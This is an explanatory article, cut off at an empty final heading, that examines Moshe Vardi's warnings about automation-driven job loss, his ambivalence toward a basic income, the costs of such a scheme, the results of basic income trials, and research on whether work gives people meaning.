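# Moshe Vardi on universal basic income and the meaning of work

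## Why did Vardi think people might need an income without a job?

Moshe Vardi is an Israeli computer scientist at Rice University. He works on automated reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to make machines draw logical conclusions, and he shared the 2000 Gödel Prize for theoretical computer science. He edited *Communications of the ACM*, the flagship magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, for a decade from 2008. Since 2012 he has warned that machines may take over most of the work that now earns people a living. He thinks societies may then have to consider a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, which he usually calls a basic income guarantee. However, he doubts that a life of leisure would satisfy anyone.

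Vardi came to the subject more or less by accident. In *A World Without Work*, a 2016 interview with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, he recalled that The Atlantic had asked him for an article about the computing pioneer Alan Turing. His draft ended with a question about jobs, and the editor preferred that part to the part about Turing. The article came out in 2012 and drew 50,000 hits in three months, while his academic papers had collected 37,000 citations in about 37 years. In its opening, which Nextgov reprinted as *The consequences of machine intelligence* (2012), Vardi distanced himself from the "Singularitarians", who expect machines to overtake human intelligence around 2045, and placed them outside the mainstream. He was interested instead in what people would do all day if machines could do almost any job.

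Most households live on wages. If machines replace workers faster than new jobs appear, the result is technological unemployment, and some people lose their living with no prospect of earning another. Vardi told Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi*, that he hoped the economy would keep creating jobs for the vast majority. But if it did so less and less, he asked, "how do we make sure that everybody can make a living?" The case for an income without a job depends on whether job creation does slow, and he spent far more effort on that question than on the payment itself.

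### The evidence he offered

Vardi made his fullest case in a talk at the University of Oxford in December 2015, which he published the following May as *Humans, machines, and the future of work* (2016). He began with four American measures: labor productivity, gross domestic product, employment and income. All four rose together from 1953 until about 1980, for so long that people came to see the link as an economic law. After that, productivity and output kept growing, while private employment and median household income flattened.

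Manufacturing was his clearest example. American factory output rose between 1950 and 2010, but factory employment fell from around 1980. The usual suspect is China, and Vardi answered with Chinese figures, in which manufacturing jobs had also begun to decline, only later. At a New York conference in June 2016 he supplied the mechanism, as Communications of the ACM reported: production workers had become twice as productive in 20 years, so factories needed about half as many of them. (That is a little too strong. It would hold if output had stood still, and Vardi's own point was that output had reached a record.)

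Vardi argued that new industries were creating too few jobs to replace those lost in factories. He cited a study which found that only 0.5% of the US labor force in 2010 worked in industries that had not existed in 2000, and added that Facebook had fewer than 13,000 employees. He then imagined two horses talking at the start of the 20th century. One has seen the first cars and worries about horses' jobs, while the other trusts that new technology will create new ones. Horse employment peaked in 1915, and most horses in the Western world are now pets.

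Earlier machines replaced horses but never made human workers obsolete. Vardi argued that this time could be different because engineers are now trying to build machines that can outcompete people at almost everything. He granted that the machines of 2015 lacked human dexterity, awareness of their surroundings and higher cognition, but many jobs require little of these.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The decoupling shows who gained from growth, but not why. Vardi wrote only that others had suggested technology as the cause, and weaker trade unions or foreign competition could have had the same effect. The 0.5% figure covers new industries, so it misses new kinds of job in old ones, such as the first data analyst at a hospital. The horse story assumes the point in dispute. Horses had little to offer but muscle, and engines had more of it. People will end up in the same position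 only if machines become better than them at nearly everything.

Vardi said in New York that the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, had fallen more or less steadily since 1990. He preferred this measure to the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking. The figures in *The Work of the Future* (Autor, 2019), a lecture by the MIT labor economist David Autor, only partly support his claim. American participation rose from 64% in 1980 to 67% in 1990, and was still 67% in 2000 before it fell to 63% in 2018. So for 20 years after the supposed break, a larger share of Americans had or were looking for work. Men's participation did fall, from 86% in 1950 to 69% in 2018, but until about 2000 the number of women entering the workforce more than made up for it.

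### What economists replied

Vardi himself reported the main objection, quoting the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff. Rogoff said that people have feared mass unemployment since the start of the industrial age. Neoclassical economists predicted that workers would find other jobs, possibly after a long adjustment, and they were mostly right.

Vardi did not dispute that technology had created jobs in the past. In the ASME interview, he asked whether this is an economic law or only a trend that will end, and said that no one really knows. He also built on Rogoff's concession about the long adjustment. He estimated that societies needed at least 200 years to adapt fully to the Industrial Revolution, and managed it only with the welfare states that followed the Second World War. In an essay that also appeared in Spanish, as *Lo que la Revolución Industrial realmente nos dice sobre el futuro*,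 he counted two communist revolutions among the costs of the transition. On this view, several generations would need something to live on during the transition even if the economists are right that the jobs always come back. That is a reason for a basic income, but it is an inference that Vardi does not draw in either text.

Autor's more specific objection was that programmers can't write down the rules for work that takes common sense or creativity, because people know more than they can explain, a difficulty called Polanyi's paradox. In his February 2015 column for Communications of the ACM, Vardi accepted this for the near term and thought a major displacement of human labor unlikely within 10 years. But Autor had also noted that machines could get around this barrier by inferring the unspoken rules from human examples, and Vardi thought it risky to bet that the barrier would hold for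 50 years. "My own bet is on disruption rather than on equilibrium and adjustment," he concluded. Later systems that learn from huge stores of human text and code have shown that he was right, at least about what machines can do.

### What exactly he predicted

Vardi's forecast appears in several versions, some stronger than others. The mildest is in his 2015 essay, *The Future of Work*, where he did not expect full automation soon but believed that by 2045 machines would be able to do "much of the work that humans can do". In the next sentence he asked about machines that can do "almost any work". Rice University used the stronger wording in February 2016 when it announced his talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). According to the announcement, *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016), he expected machines to be capable of almost any job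 within 30 years.

Both versions are about what machines will be able to do. How many people will then be out of work also depends on what the machines cost, what the law allows and what new work appears.

The famous figure of 50% unemployment appeared in Rice's announcement as a question: could the global economy adapt to more than half of people being unemployed? Headline writers were less tentative, as in TechRadar's *AI will take the jobs of half the world's population by 2045*. But they were not solely to blame, since GeekWire reported from the AAAS meeting that, according to Vardi, one person in two worldwide might be jobless within 30 years. He also did not object when the ASME interviewer said he had written of unemployment as high as 50%.

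The number is less startling given GeekWire's report that Vardi was thinking of labor force participation. The US rate was then 62.4%, so more than 37% of adults were already neither working nor looking for work. Many of them were disabled, had given up looking, or did not want or need a job. A world in which half of all adults have no job is much closer to that than to one in which half of all job-seekers fail to find work.

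His predictions about driving were more concrete. He told the AAAS meeting that about 10% of American jobs involve operating a vehicle and that most of these would disappear. *Scientists Warn that Robots and Artificial Intelligence Could Eliminate Work* (Zillman, 2016) reported an expectation of fully autonomous driving in 25 years. He told ASME that driverless cars were coming "in the next 10 years". In New York, he estimated that about 10 million jobs would eventually be lost.

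Vardi also expected mid-skilled jobs to be automated first, a theory he took from labor economists and called job polarization. He thought highly skilled work was too difficult or expensive to automate. Clearing tables in a restaurant is also hard for a robot, and a busboy earns the minimum wage, so there would be little reason to automate the job.

### The claim that the harm had already begun

From 2016 Vardi emphasized 2045 less. "The future is now," he told ASME, and he used the phrase as the title of talks he gave in 2017. The abstract of one of them, *Humans, Machines, and Work* (2019), describes technology as "hurting working Americans for the past 40 years". In slides from January 2017, *Humans, Machines, and the Future of Work* (2017), he compared manufacturing output with manufacturing jobs and also showed men's participation in the labor force. He was planning a summit in Washington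 and asked his audience whether people now widely accepted that automation harmed labor, in which case the summit could go straight to policy. He told Kumar the figure that seems to have troubled him most, which was that one in five working-class men aged 25 to 54 without a college education was not working.

This version is a weaker claim than a forecast for 2045 and is easier to test. Vardi thought societies would have to rethink how people make a living if there were a general shortage of jobs. Stagnant pay and idle men in former factory towns are serious harms, but they fall far short of such a shortage.

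### How the forecast has fared

In October 2026 Vardi told Blizovsky (2026), who interviewed him for the Israeli science site Hayadan, that he had once expected drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs and mathematicians among the last. But driverless vehicles had spread more slowly than he expected, and young researchers in mathematics and theory were asking him what place they would have. He did not say that their professions would vanish, and he advised doctoral students to be flexible and nimble.

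In 2016, Vardi predicted a shift to driverless cars within 10 years. That time has now passed, and he says the shift is behind schedule. His longer-term forecasts for driving extend to the 2040s.

In mathematics the surprise has grown since that interview. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that month, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. This fits poorly with the theory of polarization, which implies that such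 work should have been the safest. Vardi still seemed to hold part of the theory in March 2026, when he told Shapira in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives* that the next wave would hit low-skill white-collar jobs.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of how much ordinary paid work AI can do. They gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The index covers only work that people can do remotely at a computer, which excludes jobs like truck driver or busboy. Even so, a rise that large within 13 months makes the forecast of "much of the work" by 2045 look much less bold than it did in 2015. Vardi told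 Shapira that he would bet money against human-level AI by 2030, but not against it by 2050.

So far, the share of American adults with a job is about the same as it was in early 2016. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment was only 4.0% and labor force participation was 61.8%, so about 59% of adults had a job. GeekWire's figures for early 2016 also give about 59%.

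The monthly totals cannot isolate the effect of AI, and analysts read them in opposite ways. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the labor force shrank by 1 million in a year, which might look like Vardi's discouraged workers. Yet one economist Rainey quoted saw an economy at or near full employment, with few idle people left to hire. Another, in Xinhua's report, pointed to near-zero net immigration, which lowers the number of new jobs the country needs. Rainey also reported that investment in AI was helping to create factory jobs, with manufacturing adding 13,000 that month. If machines are already displacing American workers, either too few have been displaced to affect the national totals or most of them are finding something else to do.

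## Did he think a basic income would solve the problem?

Vardi never said it would. He brought up basic income several times in 2016, each time as an idea societies might have to consider, and he has said little about it since.

### What he said, in order

Vardi gave an interview to The Huffington Post in February 2016, and The Independent's *Basic income may be needed to combat robot-induced unemployment* quoted the main passage. He said the economic system requires people who are not wealthy to earn their living by working, on the assumption that there will be jobs for all who need them. He thought automation would probably break that assumption, and then "we need to rethink the very basic structure of our economic system". These remarks don't commit him to any particular policy. The basic income guarantee appears only in the reporter's paraphrase, which says governments "may have to consider"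 one, and in the headline, which uses the stronger "may be needed".

The same month, however, Rice's announcement *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* reported that Vardi questioned whether a life of leisure would benefit humanity, even if the world economy could support billions of people living that way.

Vardi discussed basic income in most detail in the 2016 interview with ASME. Asked how to plan for a future with far fewer jobs, he said, "One proposal is the basic income guarantee", and explained how it would work. He attributed the reasoning to others: "They said let's do away with this bureaucracy". The interviewer then asked what would be wrong with not working if everyone's needs were met, and Vardi gave his main reservation, that work also gives people meaning.

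His last known comment of 2016 is weaker still. In *Is Labor Day an endangered holiday?*, a Rice University press release from September, the sentence that begins "One possibility is a minimum salary for everyone" comes from the press office. Vardi himself pointed out that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and other countries were testing or seriously debating such schemes.

After that, basic income rarely comes up in the sources. Davey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, listed the six topics of Vardi's Washington summit, which ranged from education to the market power of large companies but did not include basic income. Vardi again asked how everybody could make a living, and left the question open. The radio program Texas Standard listed "universal income" among the topics of a segment with him but did not quote his view of it. In a later interview, *Considering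 the Impact of Technology on Society* in Communications of the ACM, he described working-class Americans as the losers of the past 50 years but did not propose payments to compensate them.

In March 2026 Vardi told Shapira that he put the chance of people being "screwed" by AI at 50%, by which he meant social upheaval and mass unemployment, not extinction. He began, "We'll do everything for you, but our socioeconomic system requires people to", and broke off. He had opened his 2016 argument in almost the same words. This time he went on to say that 50 years of economic growth had not produced a utopia. Basic income did not come up in that conversation or in his October interview with Blizovsky.

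At most, these statements support the claim that societies will have to consider a basic income if the economy stops creating enough jobs. It would be a mistake to call Vardi an advocate. Some heads of AI companies have gone further. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that long-term income support for much of the workforce will "likely be necessary" if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income". Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved away from the idea somewhat, saying in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and that citizens should own a share of the wealth that AI creates.

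### What $20,000 for everyone would cost

The scheme that Vardi described to ASME is simple. Everyone receives $20,000 a year, including millionaires, and the government abolishes all welfare programs.

Paying $20,000 a year to each of the roughly 342 million people in the United States would cost $6.8 trillion. The federal government spent about $7.0 trillion in total in the 2025 fiscal year. Paying only the roughly 270 million adults would cost $5.4 trillion. The comparison looked worse when Vardi gave the interview, because the scheme would have cost $6.5 trillion in 2016, when federal spending was only about $3.9 trillion. However, it now takes about $27,000 to buy what $20,000 bought in 2016.

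How much the government would save depends on what counts as welfare, which Vardi did not specify. Food stamps and cash aid for poor people who are elderly or disabled together cost less than $200 billion a year. Social Security costs about $1.6 trillion, but the average retired worker draws around $24,000 a year from it and would lose money if a $20,000 basic income replaced it. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, cost roughly $1.7 trillion, and without them people would have to buy insurance out of their basic income. Abolishing all of these programs would free about $3.5 trillion, well short of the cost of paying only adults.

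Taxes would have to cover the rest. This is less alarming than it sounds, since most people would pay the tax as well as receive the money, and what matters to them is the difference. Suppose that the government pays for the scheme with a 40% tax on all income:

| Yearly earnings | Tax at 40% | Payment | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $0 | $20,000 | gains $20,000 |
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | gains $8,000 |
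| $50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | breaks even |
| $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $20,000 | pays $380,000 |

The millionaire gets a check but pays 20 times that amount in tax. The scheme's real cost is its net cost, the money it moves from people above the break-even point to people below it. In *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017), the political philosopher Karl Widerquist calculated this for a smaller American scheme, with $12,000 for each adult, $6,000 for each child and a 50% tax rate. The gross cost was $3.4 trillion and the net cost was $539 billion, about a sixth as much.

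A 40% tax would probably be too low for Vardi's scheme, though. Americans reported about $14.8 trillion of income on their tax returns for 2022. Taxing it all at 40% would raise $5.9 trillion if nobody worked less as a result. That would pay for the adults' checks but leave well under $1 trillion for everything else the government does. The 40% tax would also have to replace the existing income tax.

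The bigger difficulty is that these sums depend on most adults earning something. In the economy Vardi feared, many more people would be in the first row of the table, receiving $20,000 and paying nothing back. The net cost would rise towards the gross cost, while the wages that now supply most of the tax would shrink. The money would have to come from whoever owned the machines. Vardi did not say who should pay, but Amodei suggests the owners in the essay that Knight quotes, where he mentions taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

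### Was it Milton Friedman's idea?

Vardi told ASME that basic income "used to be a conservative idea" and came from people like Milton Friedman, the free-market economist. This is about half right. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman proposed a negative income tax, which pays people whose income is below a threshold and taxes those above it, so a millionaire would get no check. The idea of a basic income is also much older than Friedman. In *Universal Basic Income*, Vella (2017) put its age at 500 years.

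But Vardi was right about the motive, since Friedman did want one cash payment to replace what he called a "rag bag" of welfare measures. The two schemes can also produce the same results. Under a negative income tax with a threshold of $50,000 and a rate of 40%, someone who earns nothing is $50,000 short of the threshold and receives 40% of that, or $20,000. Someone who earns $30,000 is $20,000 short and receives $8,000. The millionaire is $950,000 over and pays $380,000. These are the same results as in the table. In general, a basic income matches a negative income tax whenever the threshold equals the payment divided by the tax rate. When the Brazilian senator Eduardo Suplicy asked Friedman about basic income in 2000, he called it simply another way to introduce a negative income tax.

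The remaining differences are mostly practical. A basic income arrives every month whatever a person earns, so someone who loses a job in March already has it in April. Under a negative income tax, officials must first find out what the person earned. The amounts also differ. Friedman's 1962 example paid $300 a year to a person with no income, a little over $3,000 in today's money. He meant to relieve poverty in an economy with plenty of jobs, and never proposed the payment as a substitute for wages.

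### What the trials found

When Vardi mentioned Finland, Canada and the Netherlands in September 2016, none had started paying anyone, so he had no results to go on. What followed was more modest than early news reports had suggested. The Independent wrote that Finland was drawing up plans to give every citizen €800 a month, at a cost of €52.2 billion a year. But Finland's social insurance agency picked 2,000 unemployed people at random and paid them €560 a month through 2017 and 2018, whether or not they found work.

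In the second year, the recipients worked about 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. The government had tightened the rules for other unemployed people that January, so it isn't clear that the payment caused the difference. Recipients also rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group, although fewer than a third of each group answered the survey. Many commentators called the experiment a failure because it did so little for employment. Joanna Bryson, who teaches the governance of AI at the Hertie School in Berlin, is not enthusiastic about basic income. But in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), she did not think the experiment had totally failed, and she found the result on well-being interesting.

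The Canadian trial was really a negative income tax. Ontario enrolled about 4,000 people on low incomes and guaranteed a single person up to C$16,989 a year, minus half of anything they earned. A new provincial government cancelled the trial in 2018, about a year after it began, and never published an evaluation. Researchers at McMaster University later surveyed 217 of the recipients. Most of those who had jobs before the trial had kept working, and many reported better health. But the survey had no control group and included only people who chose to answer.

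The Dutch cities gave people already on welfare their usual benefit and varied the conditions, for example by dropping the duty to look for work, so they did not test a basic income. People without that duty found jobs about as often as people who had it.

Two later trials are more informative. The American one, which Altman backed, paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, and that their employment was 2 percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower, or 12 cents for each dollar they received. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these gains had faded by the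 second. Elizabeth Rhodes, who led the research, said that the payments were "beneficial in many ways" but had "clear limitations", according to Slashdot's *'Universal Basic Income' Isn't a Silver Bullet*.

The German trial found no drop in work. The nonprofit Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years, and the research institute DIW Berlin compared them with a control group of about 1,580. The researchers reported in April 2025 that both groups worked about 40 hours a week. The recipients were more satisfied with their lives and had saved more. When the trial began, all of them were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had middle incomes, so parents and the very poor might have responded differently. With only 122 recipients, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the American one.

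The trials suggest that a modest payment makes people work slightly less or no less at all. But they took place in economies where most people who want a job can find one, which limits what they can show about an economy without jobs. The researchers measured how many people worked less when they had the choice. If machines did most of the work, few people would have that choice, and it would matter little if they stopped looking for jobs. The most debated finding, on whether free money makes people idle, therefore has little bearing on Vardi's scenario.

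The results on well-being do not carry over easily either. Most of the German recipients were in work, so the money came on top of a wage. Finland's trial came closest to the situation Vardi had in mind, because everyone in it was unemployed at the start, but they still lived among people with jobs and could hope to find one. Cash seems to have made temporary unemployment easier to bear, but that is weak evidence about people who expect never to work again. A new trial today would have the same problem. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported that the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market.

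Small trials also leave out the rest of the economy. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) cites the futurist Martin Ford, who argues that businesses will run out of customers if nothing replaces wages as a source of consumers' money. Paying 1,000 people in two states cannot test this. A large experiment in Kenya, in which the charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in some villages, comes closer to testing it. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that people there did not work less overall, though many moved from wage labor into running their own small businesses. But those villagers had plenty of work to do, and foreign donors supplied the money.

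Recipients in a trial also know roughly how long the money will last, and most can fall back on a job when it stops. People in a jobless economy would depend permanently on the payment and on the governments that set it. Bryson worries that a government that ran short of money could "just cut off the spigot". Ontario's government did much the same in 2018, though the people who lost their payments could still look for work.

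## Why did he think money could not replace work?

Vardi would still have objected to a basic income even if a government could afford it and never cut it. In his 2015 essay, he pictured a large class of have-nots living on government subsidies while machines did the work, and he did not find this "a promising future". He gave his reason: "I believe that work is essential to human well-being." He made the rest of the argument piece by piece over the next ten years.

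### The argument, put together

Vardi never set it out step by step, but his statements add up to something like this:

1. Work gives people an identity and a sense of their own value.
2. People find meaning in overcoming difficulties, and most of them meet those difficulties at work.
3. A life of leisure offers entertainment, but little identity and too little difficulty.
4. A basic income replaces the wage and nothing else.
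5. Therefore, a society could solve the income problem and still not know whether people can live well without work.

In the interview with ASME, Vardi said that "we define ourselves by what we do" and noted that people who have just met ask each other "What do you do?" and not what they had for lunch. In March 2026 he told Shapira that people who lose their jobs also lose their "sense of value". The question "What do you do?" is a clue to what people with careers care about, but it is also a habit of conversation, and retired people can answer it too.

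He told Shapira that people are proud of what was hard for them and that nobody boasts of having done something trivial. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, he said, does not want a robot to carry them up. "I think life without challenges is meaningless," he concluded, though he added that the challenges should come in the right amount and include some failures. He himself does not write with AI because he finds out what he thinks by writing. These remarks bear on jobs only if most people meet their challenges at work, which is an inference, since he did not say so.

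Vardi used ancient Rome as his example of the emptiness of leisure. In 2015 he compared supporting a population on subsidies to the Roman practice of *panem et circenses*, or bread and circuses. He told ASME that Rome had slaves who, "like robots, did all the work", and that one solution was to give the people cheap grain and entertainment. He wondered whether the modern version would be spectator sports and reality shows.

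Rome is a poor precedent, though, because the grain ration covered only part of a household's needs, and most of the free poor worked as porters, builders or shopkeepers. The poet Juvenal, who coined the phrase "bread and circuses", was complaining that citizens had given up politics rather than work.

The argument's conclusion is also more modest, and much easier to defend, than Vardi's statement that work is essential to well-being. That statement implies that people can't live well without work, yet in the same essay he called the consequences for quality of life "wide open", and he told ASME that no one really has an answer.

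### Eden, Aristotle and free flour

In Rice's announcement of his 2016 talk, *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?*, Vardi described the search for meaning after the end of "In the sweat of thy face shalt thou eat bread" as perhaps humanity's greatest challenge ever. In Genesis, God says these words to Adam when he imposes work as a punishment. Vardi's 2015 essay comes close to treating the expulsion from Eden as a gain. Before it, Adam and Eve frolicked naked in a garden full of food and were "no better than apes". Afterwards they had to work, but they also had knowledge, and their descendants mastered fire, invented agriculture and launched the Industrial Revolution. Full automation would lift the punishment, but Vardi asked whether people would be happy "just frolicking" and what would drive progress once they had no toil to escape.

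Vardi left out that, in Genesis, God puts Adam in the garden "to dress it and to keep it". Adam had something useful to do before the expulsion, but he didn't have to do it to eat. A person with a basic income and a garden would be in much the same position.

Vardi also invoked Aristotle, who put *eudaimonia*, or human flourishing, at the center of his ethics. Vardi asked whether people could achieve it without work. Aristotle thought that working for a living got in the way. Susskind (2023) points out in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* that Aristotle wanted citizens to avoid the life of artisans and tradesmen, which he called "ignoble and inimical to excellence". He imagined shuttles that wove by themselves, so that masters would need no slaves. But he thought leisure was for study and politics and that living for amusement was absurd, so he would have agreed with Vardi about reality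 shows, though not about jobs.

Vardi's darkest illustration comes from his Oxford talk, where he retold a play by Theodor Herzl, the founder of political Zionism. Herzl first wrote it as a short story, *Solon in Lydia* (1900), and then as a three-act play, *Solon in Lydien* (1904). It is set at the court of King Croesus, and its characters include the Athenian lawgiver Solon and the fabulist Aesop. A Greek called Eukosmos discovers how to make flour without growing wheat, so most people no longer need to work. This is disastrous for society, and in the end Eukosmos drinks poisoned wine so that his method will die with him. According to Kedem Auctions' sale note for a first edition of *Solon in Lydien*, Herzl was writing about technological change in the Vienna of his day.

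Vardi took from the play the fear that people without work become "dissatisfied, restless and even dangerous". He raised a similar fear about the present with Shapira, explaining American politics by working-class resentment and asking what would happen when white-collar workers lost their jobs too. A play can't show that he is right. American factory workers don't settle the matter either, because they lost good wages as well as work, while the people in the play still get their flour.

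### Does he mean a job, or anything hard?

Vardi uses "work" for at least three different things. One is paid employment, as in the question "What do you do?" Another is a challenge, such as climbing Kilimanjaro, which is unpaid and of no use to anyone else. A third is unpaid but useful activity. He told Shapira that women without jobs "actually work, just not for pay", and usually take care of someone young or old. Men without jobs, he said, often play video games, which he called a "pretty bleak future for humanity".

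This remark seriously weakens his argument. If caring for a child or a parent gives a woman's life meaning, then people can have meaning without a job. A basic income would not take that meaning away from her, and it would give her money of her own.

Video games also pose a problem for Vardi's argument. A good game is a long series of difficulties, with plenty of failures, and designers carefully adjust how hard it is. If Vardi still finds playing games an empty way to live, it must be because nothing depends on the result. So he must value something besides challenge, probably being useful to other people.

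He also objected to games because machines will play them better than people. He said the same about poetry, and called it "incredibly naive" to expect everyone without a job to become an artist. IEET's *Summary of Jaron Lanier's "Who Owns the Future?"*, from a think tank on technology and ethics, points out that people still enjoy chess even though the best computers play it better than any human. The same applies to Vardi's own example of mountain climbing, since a helicopter can get up a mountain faster than any climber.

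Some of Vardi's opponents defend leisure itself. In *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*, Skidelsky (2019) asked why people find it so hard to accept that the end of necessary labor could let them live "wisely, agreeably, and well", a phrase from John Maynard Keynes. Skidelsky also cited Bertrand Russell's essay *In Praise of Idleness* (1932). Vardi knew this tradition, and his 2012 article mentioned Keynes's forecast that most people would work only 15 hours a week by 2030. In *if machines do all the work what will humans do*, the philosopher Chopra (2012) quoted that passage as an example of optimism.

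But neither Keynes nor Russell wanted to abolish work. Russell proposed a four-hour day. Keynes admitted that people dreaded an age of leisure, and he thought they would need some work to be content. He wrote that three hours a day would satisfy "the old Adam in most of us". Even among people who praise idleness, few defend the leisure-only life that Vardi attacks.

The only part of his argument that holds up is the claim that people need demanding activity that matters to someone else, and this does not by itself show that they need jobs. A basic income could pay the rent of someone who coaches a football team or looks after a neighbor, but it could not organize these activities. A job comes with tasks, colleagues and a boss who notices when an employee is missing. A person living on a monthly payment would have to find substitutes for all of these, which not everyone is good at.

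Care work may not be safe from automation either. Vardi told Shapira that he had never believed empathy would protect human jobs, and that virtual companions can already fake it. He called friendship with them "ersatz", because nobody ever quarrels or breaks a promise. If machines took over much of the care of old people, those who now do it unpaid would also have less to do. However, a lack of other carers isn't why most parents look after their children.

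### How many people find meaning in their jobs?

Susskind, an economist at King's College London, reviewed the research on work and meaning and concluded that the link between them is "highly contingent". It varies with the person, job, place and period. In a survey of 17 advanced economies, 25% of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gave their lives meaning. In American surveys, about half of workers said they got a sense of identity from their job, and almost 70% were either not engaged in their work or actively disengaged from it. Almost 40% of British people thought their work made no meaningful contribution to the world.

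Susskind concludes that work can be enough to give a life meaning but is certainly not necessary. He points to people who find meaning in hobbies, volunteering and unpaid care. This contradicts Vardi's claim that work is essential, at least as a claim about everyone. Still, a quarter of all adults is a great many people. Also, most of the people surveyed were not facing the loss of their work, and someone who doesn't think of a job as a source of meaning may miss it badly when it is gone.

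### What jobless men do all day

Vardi told Shapira that "we have data" on jobless men and video games, but did not name a study. The best-known study supports him only in part. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) used diaries in which Americans recorded how they had spent the previous day. Jobless men aged 21 to 30 spent 5.4 hours a week on recreational computing in 2004–2007 and 12 hours in 2014–2017, when it took up more of their time than socializing.

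That is a large increase, but 12 hours a week is less than two hours a day, and it includes social media and web browsing as well as games. Men aged 31 to 55, with and without jobs, averaged only about an hour of gaming a week in both periods. The diaries fit Vardi's remark better for women. Young women, with and without jobs, spent about 26 hours a week on housework and childcare in 2014–2017, compared with about 14 for young men.

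Aguiar and colleagues estimate that better games and other computer entertainment reduced young men's working hours by about 2%, or nearly half of the total decline since 2004. To that extent, young men worked less because games had improved, rather than turning to games because they had lost their jobs. In a 2017 version of the paper, the same economists reported that young men had become happier during the 2000s, while older men had become less happy. This does not fit well with the prediction of a bleak future, although men who are content at 25 may not be content at 50.

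Men without jobs are also an unusual group in today's economy. The economist Alan Krueger found in *Where Have All the Workers Gone?* (2017) that nearly half of American men of prime working age who were outside the labor force took pain medication every day. The way sick men spend their time is a poor guide to what healthy men would do if nobody needed them to work.

### Work against cash in a refugee camp

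Many studies have found that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives, and that the lost income explains only part of the difference. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men in and out of work and found that their satisfaction fell when they lost their jobs by much more than the lost income could explain. Comparing the same men over time removes permanent differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament. But a man who loses his job may have fallen ill or quarreled with his boss first, and either could make him unhappy.

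An experiment can get around this problem. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had fled mass violence in Myanmar, into three groups for eight weeks. One group received 450 taka a week (about $5.30) for answering a short survey. Another received the same amount on average but had to work for it, and a control group received 50 taka. The job was to walk around the neighborhood four times a day and record on picture sheets what 15 neighbors were doing. It took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week.

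The researchers combined seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, into an index of well-being. Compared with the control group, the workers scored 0.21 units higher. The people who got only cash scored 0.06 higher, too little to distinguish from no effect. The workers' symptoms of depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations, while a year of weekly counseling in the same camps had reduced them by 0.15. Only life satisfaction rose with cash as well as with work.

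After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week. About 70% were willing to do it for nothing. About 55% preferred working unpaid to receiving 200 taka, roughly their average savings, for answering a brief survey. (In the abstract, Hussam and colleagues put the share who would forgo cash at 66%.)

The experiment with refugees is the best evidence for Vardi's view that money can't replace work. None of the basic income trials offered anyone a job for comparison, whereas in this experiment the same money did far more good when it came with a job. It is weaker evidence that the work has to be a job. Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organized a similar activity for themselves and did not, which suggests that working for an employer adds something. But no group did voluntary work or ran its own project, so the experiment can't separate the effect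 of employment from the effect of being useful. Since so many workers were willing to continue without pay, the wage was evidently not the main attraction. If they had a basic income to live on, volunteering for an organization that wanted their help might have done them as much good.

The details do not fit Vardi's emphasis on idleness and challenge very well. The refugees who had been most idle beforehand gained no more than the others. The clearest explanation the researchers found was that workers saw themselves as more valuable to their families. This effect was almost entirely among men, who ranked themselves higher within the family when they worked and lower when they received only cash. Women ranked themselves higher either way. The men came from a society that expected them to be breadwinners, and the cash may have felt like a handout to some of them.

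The camp resembled the world Vardi fears in one respect, which is that joblessness was normal. Refugees could not legally take formal jobs in Bangladesh, and only 11% of those in the study had worked in the previous month. Nobody could reasonably blame a man for being out of work, yet work still helped. But these were poor and traumatized people with very little to do, and the job was easy, new to them and short. Hussam and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and warn against applying it to other places. It can't show how people would feel if they had enough money, freedom to travel and no memory of a time when men were supposed to earn.

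### When joblessness is normal

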